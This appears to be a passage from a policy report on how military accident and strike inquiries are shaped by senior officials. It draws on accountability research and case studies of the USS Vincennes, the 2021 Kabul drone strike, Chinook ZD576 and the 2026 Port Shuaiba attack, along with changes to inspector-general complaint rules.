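### Answering to someone whose view is known

A board writes for a senior reader and can often guess what that reader hopes to find. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how knowing an audience's views affects people's thinking. They asked 325 people about four political questions, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group learned that the other participant was consistently liberal, some learned that the person was consistently conservative, and some learned nothing about the person's views.

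Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards. Two coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving 1 to those that saw only one side and higher scores to those that weighed several considerations and connected them.

| Expected listener | Position, if thoughts came first (7 = most liberal) | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first |
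|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before answering, those expecting a liberal listener gave answers about 0.7 points more liberal than people who answered anonymously, and those expecting a conservative listener gave answers about 0.4 points more conservative. People who did not know the listener's views thought in the most complex way. Once people had committed to a position, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler. The same may happen to an investigator who has already announced a cause.

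In one study, people who had time to think before stating a position shifted significantly towards their listener's view, whereas people who had to answer straight away did not. Much of that shift was associated with a change in the thoughts they wrote down. Tetlock and colleagues suggested that people had tried to see the issue as the listener would. Members of a long inquiry might likewise have more time to absorb their commander's view, and could sincerely believe the conclusions they reached.

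The listener in this experiment was another participant with no power over anyone's career, which suggests a board would feel more pressure from a commander. But the questions were matters of opinion, so moving towards the listener's view was not a mistake. A board has physical evidence that may contradict its commander, which should make it harder to agree with him.

Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

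*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Hall (2015) cites the review for the finding that accountability can both reduce and amplify bias. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) counted 266 experiments on accountability reported up to 2016. Many of these used auditors, whose work is closer to an investigator's than a student's is.

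Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. An Air Force board seldom has such an audience, because its report goes to a commander whose interests are obvious. The Air Force could come closer to this by telling board members at the start that outside reviewers, chosen only after the report was finished, would examine their reasoning.

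Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, applied this research to intelligence analysts. They compared judging analysts on whether they were right with judging them on how they reasoned, such as whether they described the quality of their sources and considered alternatives. A board's conclusion is hard to check if the engine is at the bottom of the sea, so the board's reasoning is usually easier to judge. Tetlock and Mellers warn that such reviews can turn into rituals, which is roughly what happened to the Nimrod's safety case. They want agencies to test new accountability systems in controlled field trials before relying on them.

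### What investigators look for and where they stop

Studies of working investigators suggest that a board's methods and resources may matter as much as its members' reasoning. In 2009, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined the assumptions in investigation manuals about how accidents happen. All the manuals treated an accident as the end of a line of causes, though several causes could combine along the way. The causes investigators found reflected these assumptions, and each cause typically became a problem to fix.

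*One event three investigation* proposes that public bodies with different functions could explain the same event differently and recommend different changes, an idea it summarises as "What You Look For Is What You Find". The British and American inquiries into the Patriot in 2003 fit that idea to some extent, since they explained the failed identification signals differently. An article published by IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, includes Leveson's STAMP among the ready-made models that shape an investigation, so choosing a newer model doesn't remove that influence.

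*Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) compared two years of reports from national accident boards in three Scandinavian countries. Most of the causes in the reports concerned equipment, physical processes and individual actions, and far fewer concerned organisations or regulators. Cedergren and Petersen described the choice of where to stop asking why as arbitrary. In interviews, they found that investigators tended to concentrate on their own areas of expertise. An earlier version of the study, *Learning from accident investigations* (2010), concluded that boards with a broader mandate were better able to examine an accident from several angles.

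This finding probably applies to military boards, because it concerns who sits on a board and what its orders allow. If a board like the one for the August 2025 Reaper crash investigated an error by machine-learning software, its maintenance specialist could find a faulty part, but the board would need outside help to find a gap in the training data.

For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which someone could apply a practical remedy. For example, an investigation might stop at a faulty wire that is easy to replace and not go on to a purchasing policy that is hard to change. The researchers found many reasons why recommendations didn't match the causes, and most were organisational problems like those investigators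 find behind accidents, with flawed thinking playing a smaller part.

Interviews are weak evidence of whether investigators settle on an answer too early, because people who do so may not know it. Investigators can more easily describe a small budget or an unhelpful manager. The experiments can catch errors of judgement that people don't notice in themselves, but they leave out budgets, managers and engineers.

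*The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. The investigators considered staffing for investigations rather scarce and made too little use of data from earlier risk analyses and audits. A military board that neglected such records could miss a warning like the fire risk recorded in the Nimrod's hazard log. Reading a hazard log takes hours, so even a board with a short deadline has time for it.

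None of these studies tested a military board, and Swedish civilian investigators don't work for the commander who lost the aircraft.

### The case for a deadline

Waiting for calmer conditions can also harm an investigation by leaving much less evidence to examine. Witnesses forget details and talk to one another. Companies overwrite old software, and people clear away debris, as they had done at many Scud craters before the Army's engineer arrived in 1991.

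A long inquiry can also leave the same fault in service. Suppose a fleet flies 100 hours a day and a hidden fault destroys one aircraft every 10,000 flight hours, on average. The expected loss would be 0.3 aircraft over 30 days and about 3.5 over 347 days, the time between the August Reaper crash and its public report.

More time doesn't guarantee more caution either. Of the two boards that investigated lost Reapers, the one that took longer blamed a part that nobody had examined, and the quicker one declined to. Two cases are too few to show whether slower inquiries are generally less careful.

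A published deadline also lets people outside the inquiry see when it is overdue. The Pentagon could keep describing the Minab inquiry as continuing partly because it had never committed to a date.

### Warning first and explaining later

Investigators can reduce the conflict between speed and care by first issuing an interim safety alert on what everyone who uses the same equipment should check or avoid now. They can report the cause of the accident later.

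A safety board needs less evidence to send an alert than a legal board needs to name a cause. Suppose a safety board thinks there is a 20% chance that other aircraft have the same damaged wire, and that if they do, one more aircraft worth $20 million will crash within a year. The expected loss is $4 million. If inspecting the whole fleet costs $1 million, an alert is worth sending at any probability above 5%. A legal board that named the wire as the cause when the probability was only 20% would be wrong four times out of five.

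The Patriot's clock error shows that an alert needs to explain very little, but it has to give a number or an instruction. As soon as the project office saw the Israeli recordings, it could have told every battery to restart its computer every eight hours, before anyone had worked out why the tracking window drifted. Its actual warning gave no number of hours, so crews could not tell when to act.

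The two American accident boards could divide the work in this way, but there is no quick inquiry like the safety board's after a strike on the wrong target. After Minab, Centcom could, without stating whose missile hit the school or what part Maven played, have ordered staff to recheck every target whose database entry was more than a few years old.

Alerts are harder to write for learned software than for hardware. Mechanics can inspect a wire, but if a jet may have failed to see its partner against the sun, the alert can only restrict how pilots use the jet, for example by keeping it further from crewed aircraft at dawn and dusk. The jet is less useful to its unit until investigators find the cause, and commanders may resist the restriction if the suspicion is weak. Units would also start to ignore alerts if too many were false alarms.

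An alert can also influence the later finding. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues suggests that people who have committed to an explanation then look for reasons to defend it. A commander who has signed an alert attributing the failure to a wire may find it awkward to approve a report that gives a different cause. The alert should therefore give the instruction and list the explanations still under investigation, and someone outside the legal board should write it.

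Separating issuing safety alerts from assigning blame helps units that need to know whether their aircraft is safe to fly tomorrow. It is much less useful to a minister who wants to tell the public who was to blame, because alerts are designed to leave that question open.

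## Cases in which senior officials spoke or ruled before the evidence was in

A president or general has usually given the press an account of a disaster within a day, so investigators report to people who have already taken a position. This happened after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 and after an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. When an RAF Chinook helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, two senior officers blamed the pilots although the board of inquiry had not. The US Army's report on the drone attack at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, which reached the press in December 2026, came from an inquiry that was not meant to assign fault.

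None of these inquiries was about AI. The cruiser's radar computers and the helicopter's engine controls followed rules that programmers had written. People watching video picked the target in Kabul, and the Port Shuaiba report covers radar, shelters and medical care.

These are also cases that somebody later exposed, so they can't show how often officials get it wrong. Working out a rate would require a list of every inquiry in which an official spoke early or a superior stepped in, including those where the first account was right. Nobody appears to have compiled such a list.

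| Case | First official account | Who investigated | Time to publication | What the findings changed | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 | Same day: the airliner was off course and flying fast at the ship | A rear admiral and a naval team | 47 days | The facts about the flight, but not the claim of self-defence | Central Command, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Secretary |
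| Chinook ZD576, 2 June 1994 | June 1995: both pilots were grossly negligent | A three-officer RAF board | About a year | Nothing until 2011, when the government set the blame aside | Two air marshals |
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | Same day: the strike removed a threat. Three days later: "righteous" | Central Command, then the Air Force's inspector general | 66 days, summary only | Procedures, on paper. Nobody was disciplined | The Defense Secretary |
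| Port Shuaiba, 1 March 2026 | Few details for nine months | Army investigators | Unpublished, but the press had a redacted copy by day 276 | No discipline recommended | The command that ordered the inquiry |

Officials influenced these inquiries by taking a position before the evidence was in, reviewing findings in which they had an interest, narrowing the question, or holding back the report. Most of the cases involve more than one of these.

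### The airliner and the ship's tapes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

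In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" and promised a full investigation. That afternoon, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that, on the information available, he judged that the local commanders had fired in self-defence (Los Angeles Times, 1988). His caveat was reasonable, but he also made some very definite claims about the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared those claims with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation.

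| | Crowe on 3 July | Fogarty's report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside it |

The altitude error mattered most because an attacking fighter may dive at a ship, while an airliner that has just taken off climbs. The Pentagon had also said the aircraft was sending a military identification signal along with its civilian one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), ABC News learned from officials familiar with the inquiry that the airliner had sent only the civilian signal and that the military one came from a distant plane.

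Fogarty could correct all this because the ship's radar and weapons computers had recorded the signals they processed on magnetic tape, as the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* explains. Nine days after the shootdown, Reuters' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* had published other evidence against the first account. It quoted officials who said that two other American warships nearby had reported that the plane was not descending. If Crowe had heard from those ships before he spoke, he would have had a reason to leave out the dive.

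According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the ship destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting it, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first seeing it as a threat. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the numbers to fit, much like the subjects in the freezing experiments who stuck to their first impression.

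Officials took this to mean that people had failed and the machine had worked. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings the same way before their release. But Fogarty also wanted the Navy to study whether Aegis should show altitude on its large screens, where the captain could have seen it himself. A display that makes it easy to mistake a climbing aircraft for a diving one is partly at fault, even if its numbers are correct.

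Fogarty reported on 28 July. His report went through Central Command to Crowe, who endorsed it on 18 August even though it contradicted what he had told the public. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved it the next day. At the news conference on the report's release, Crowe listed the crew's mistakes himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

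The reviews upheld Reagan's verdict of self-defence, and it may have been right, since a captain whose crew tells him that a fighter is diving at his ship has good reason to fire. But everyone who reviewed the verdict worked for Reagan, who had announced it on the first day. Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the findings "as modified by the subsequent endorsers", according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure it had reported. American officials also said in 1988 that the fight took place in international waters, but in 1992 Admiral Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired.

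Automatic recording is the best protection against this kind of early mistake. Recordings from the Vincennes allowed investigators to correct the first official account within seven weeks. Patriot batteries had no such recorders in 1991, and the argument about their performance lasted most of a decade.

### A "righteous" strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours and destroyed it with a drone missile. Central Command said that day that it had removed a threat to the airport and that large secondary explosions pointed to explosives in the car. On 1 September General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the attack a "righteous strike" and said that the military had followed its procedures.

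The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. On 10 September a New York Times investigation, based partly on security-camera film, suggested that the suspicious containers in his car held water. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike a "tragic mistake".

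Military analysts noticed possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within about three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to documents that the newspaper obtained through a lawsuit and reported in January 2023. It isn't publicly known whether this information had reached Milley when he spoke three days later.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then gave the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who was outside Central Command but still inside the department, 45 days to review the strike. On 3 November, Said reported that he had found no violation of the law and no negligence. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Staff who thought they were following a bomber saw each stop and each container as part of a plot. Said also found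 that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he considered this easy to miss at the time.

Said recommended giving strike teams a "red team", a few people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The Pentagon took up the idea in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which also led to the specialist teams that Hegseth later cut. A red team is a sensible answer to confirmation bias, but the Pentagon abandoned much of the program around it before anyone could measure how well it worked. In December 2021, Austin accepted his commanders' advice that nobody should be disciplined.

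The first account of the Kabul strike lasted less than three weeks, mostly because journalists could reach the family and film the site. Journalists were much less able to check what happened in Minab, where Iran kept most foreign reporters out.

### The air marshals and the Chinook

Chinook ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in south-west Scotland, in poor visibility on 2 June 1994. The crash killed the crew of four and 25 passengers, most of them intelligence specialists on their way from Northern Ireland to a conference near Inverness. The helicopter had no flight data recorder or cockpit voice recorder.

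A board of three RAF officers reported early in 1995 that the most probable cause was that the crew had chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground, but it did not find the pilots negligent. Two senior officers asked to comment on the report, Air Vice-Marshal John Day and his superior, Air Chief Marshal Sir William Wratten, both concluded that the pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been negligent to a gross degree. The Ministry of Defence made that finding public in June 1995. RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

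The air marshals relied heavily on data recovered from the helicopter's navigation computer, which showed that the crew had selected the next point on their route shortly before the crash. The crew therefore presumably knew how close the headland was. The air marshals reasoned that the crew should already have turned away, slowed down or climbed to a safe height, and were therefore negligent regardless of anything that went wrong in the last few seconds.

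But that argument holds only if the pilots were in full control when they selected the next point and were flying towards land they couldn't see. No recording showed either. A yachtsman who saw the helicopter shortly beforehand said it was flying level below the cloud. The civilian inspector who examined the wreckage found no sign of a fault that would explain the crash, though he could not rule out a jam in the flight controls.

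The engines were the other source of doubt. ZD576 was a newly upgraded model in which a computer controlled the fuel supply to each engine. In 1993 a software company stopped checking the computer's program after finding 486 anomalies in less than a fifth of it. The ministry's own test centre at Boscombe Down wanted the program rewritten, and had stopped flying the upgraded model around the time of the crash. The ministry replied that none of the anomalies threatened safety and that the engines appeared to have been running normally on impact.

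Nobody has shown that the software caused the crash, but under the RAF's rule a realistic possibility that it did was enough to clear the pilots. If a fair assessor had put the chance of pilot error at 90%, the board would have been right to call it the most probable cause, but the air marshals' finding would still have broken the rule.

Several outside reviews questioned the air marshals' finding against the pilots. In 1996 the Scottish sheriff who held the fatal accident inquiry could not conclude that the pilots had caused the crash. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the finding in 2000, and a House of Lords committee decided unanimously in 2002 that the air marshals had not been justified. Ministers refused to change it, largely on the ground that there was no new evidence. This did not answer the critics, who mostly objected to how the air marshals had used the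 existing evidence. In 2010 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, asked a retired judge, Lord Philip, to review the case. Philip recommended in July 2011 that the finding be set aside, and Fox accepted this and apologised to the pilots' families. The cause of the crash remains unknown.

Day and Wratten defended the finding against the pilots as their honest reading of the evidence, and nothing public shows that they meant to protect the helicopter or the people who had approved it. But the RAF had put the aircraft into service, and blaming the pilots turned attention away from that decision. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, the superiors' changes removed a censure.

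The strict standard of proof failed to prevent this outcome because the officers who applied it were the ones it was meant to restrain, and no one outside the RAF could enforce it. Publishing both opinions worked better, though slowly, because critics could see that the board had not found negligence and could ask what the air marshals knew that the board didn't. The Defence Safety Authority now investigates serious accidents, so air marshals no longer have the opportunity to overrule a board in this way, though a minister can still object to a report.

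### An inquiry that was not looking for fault

Unlike the Chinook verdict, the Port Shuaiba report blames nobody. An unnamed official said the investigators were looking for facts, not wrongdoing. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* identifies the inquiry as a "15-6", after the Army regulation that governs it. The Army also uses that regulation to investigate misconduct, so the investigators' assignment, rather than the regulation, limited the inquiry. The official added that the Army would have reconsidered its approach if the investigators had discovered malfeasance, but they were less likely to discover it because they were not looking for it.

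The report still judged the commanders, concluding that "every effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life". To support that claim, the investigators would have had to ask what else the commanders could have done and why they hadn't done it. The Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) found that the claim conflicts with sworn statements in the same report. One soldier told investigators that the command post was a trailer surrounded by concrete walls, that the bunker had no doors and that troops were still filling sandbags on the day the war began. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw logistics in the region, said the bunkers were adequate and had upgraded doors. Photographs or supply records could probably settle whether the bunker had doors.

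Other findings raise questions that the report doesn't pursue. The radar didn't detect the drone, and a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike. The keys to the casualty evacuation vehicles were in the building the drone destroyed. Another soldier said the Army's regional command had told them counter-drone equipment at the site "was not a priority".

The regional command, US Army Central, also ordered the inquiry. Hinson and the unit's commander had moved the troops to the port on orders from US Army Central and Central Command. Lieutenant General Patrick Frank, who led all Army forces in the region at the time, is now second-in-command at Central Command, and the Trump administration has nominated him to lead Northern Command. Two years earlier, after a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan, an internal investigation found that Frank's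 command had turned down a request for more air defences. The military can therefore trace an attack to decisions at that level when it investigates them.

If a commander sets too narrow a question for an investigation, people inside the military can complain to someone else. Major Stephen Ramsbottom sent his complaint to the House and Senate armed services committees on 13 November, and no outside investigation had followed by early December. Within the military, complaints usually go to an inspector general, and the Pentagon has been changing the rules for those complaints since 2025.

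### New time limits for inspectors general

On 30 September 2025 Hegseth told generals at Quantico, Virginia, that the inspector general process "has been weaponized". A memo he issued that day, *IG Oversight and Reform*, ordered the military departments to work with the Pentagon's Inspector General on new rules for complaints. The Inspector General's office was then investigating Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app to discuss strikes in Yemen. According to Reuters' *Assault on oversight* (2025), the memo did not affect that case.

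| Rule | Case for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a complaint's credibility within seven duty days | Weak complaints end sooner and investigators can concentrate on serious ones | Assessment takes experts, who are often overworked |
| Update the subject, the commander and the complainant every 14 days | People learn where their case stands | A suspect may learn what investigators plan to do next |
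| Dismiss complaints made more than a year after the event, unless there is compelling new evidence | Old disputes don't follow people for years | Retaliation can come long after the event, and the memo doesn't define "compelling" |
| Track people who make repeated complaints without credible evidence | Fewer attempts to settle scores | Some repeat complainants turn out to be right |

ABC News (2025) reported a further limit of 30 days for investigations that commanders order. The memo also asked the departments to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the seven-day limit.

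Supporters can point to a real problem. The military has about two million people, and an open complaint can delay a promotion or even a retirement. Some current and former officials told Reuters that people use complaints to settle scores. Faith Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a critic of the memo, told Nextgov in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) that the credibility check and the regular updates could be useful. She objected to the memo's assumption that complaints are usually false or malicious.

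Whistleblower Aid, a legal group, called the changes a "coordinated assault" on oversight. Its chief lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, described a former client who complained repeatedly about contracts and whose last disclosures helped prove a contractor's multimillion-dollar fraud. Reuters also reported that a retired four-star admiral had just received a six-year sentence for bribery in a case that began with a tip to an inspector general's hotline.

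In a November letter published by House Oversight Democrats (2025), the senior Democrats on two House committees argued that the deadlines conflicted with the law. They noted that service inspectors general must report allegations against senior officials to the Pentagon's Inspector General within five working days, and that the Pentagon gets 60 days to review complaints of reprisal. The conflict is less clear than they suggest, because an office can report an allegation on day five and still be assessing it on day seven. Their better point is that the memo did not say what happens to a complaint still being assessed at the deadline, which an understaffed office could treat as not credible.

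The Army answered some of these objections when it put the memo into practice. *Army Directive 2026-05*, issued on 19 March 2026, lets an inspector general keep a complaint for further work after seven duty days. It exempts cases referred by the Pentagon's hotline from the seven-day check. The updates may describe the next steps but may not name witnesses or summarise evidence. These details come from *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026), published by STL.News, a small outlet that plainly favours the change.

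The directive also says that an inspector general who refers a credible complaint to a command cannot direct what the command does with it. This partly restates old practice, since Army inspectors general never commanded anyone. But it means that a complaint that a command got its own inquiry wrong may end up back with that command.

The Army now expects commands to finish investigations arising from these referrals within 30 duty days, with extensions for good cause. That is enough time for some inquiries. Fogarty reported 25 days after the airliner went down, and Said took roughly 30 working days. Both had recordings of the event and no wreckage to examine. The Chinook board, which had wreckage but no flight recorder, took about eight months.

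On 6 October 2026 Hegseth went further and restricted anonymous complaints. According to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), from the small Ohio news site J News Network, inspector-general offices will consider them only if they allege fraud, waste or abuse, or contain specific and credible evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger. An anonymous tip that a company had falsified drone test results would still qualify as alleged fraud. A technician who suspected a drone was unsafe but had no documents would have to give a name or stay quiet. The military has published nothing that shows how many complaints the new rules have stopped or how many of those were sound.

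### Finished reports that stay unpublished

The Port Shuaiba inquiry ended in June 2026, but the Army did not begin briefing the bereaved families until mid-November. The Pentagon said it wanted the families to hear the findings before the public did, which is a good reason for a delay of days or weeks but doesn't explain one of five months. The families then received a copy of nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them entirely blank, and the press obtained it on 2 December. The Minab report has not come out.

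Deadlines have helped a little. Said met his deadline, partly because it started with his appointment and Austin had announced it. A deadline that starts when an inquiry is complete, as the House committee proposed for Minab, is much easier to avoid. But Said's deadline did not require him to publish his findings. He briefed reporters, but his full report stayed classified.

In the Kabul case, a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit got further, producing the strike video in January 2022 and the papers about the analysts' early warnings a year later, 16 months after the strike. By then Milley's statement had long been discredited and Austin had closed the question of discipline. Sixteen months may be too late for a weapon still in use, since the Air Force placed production orders about ten weeks after the YFQ-42A crash.
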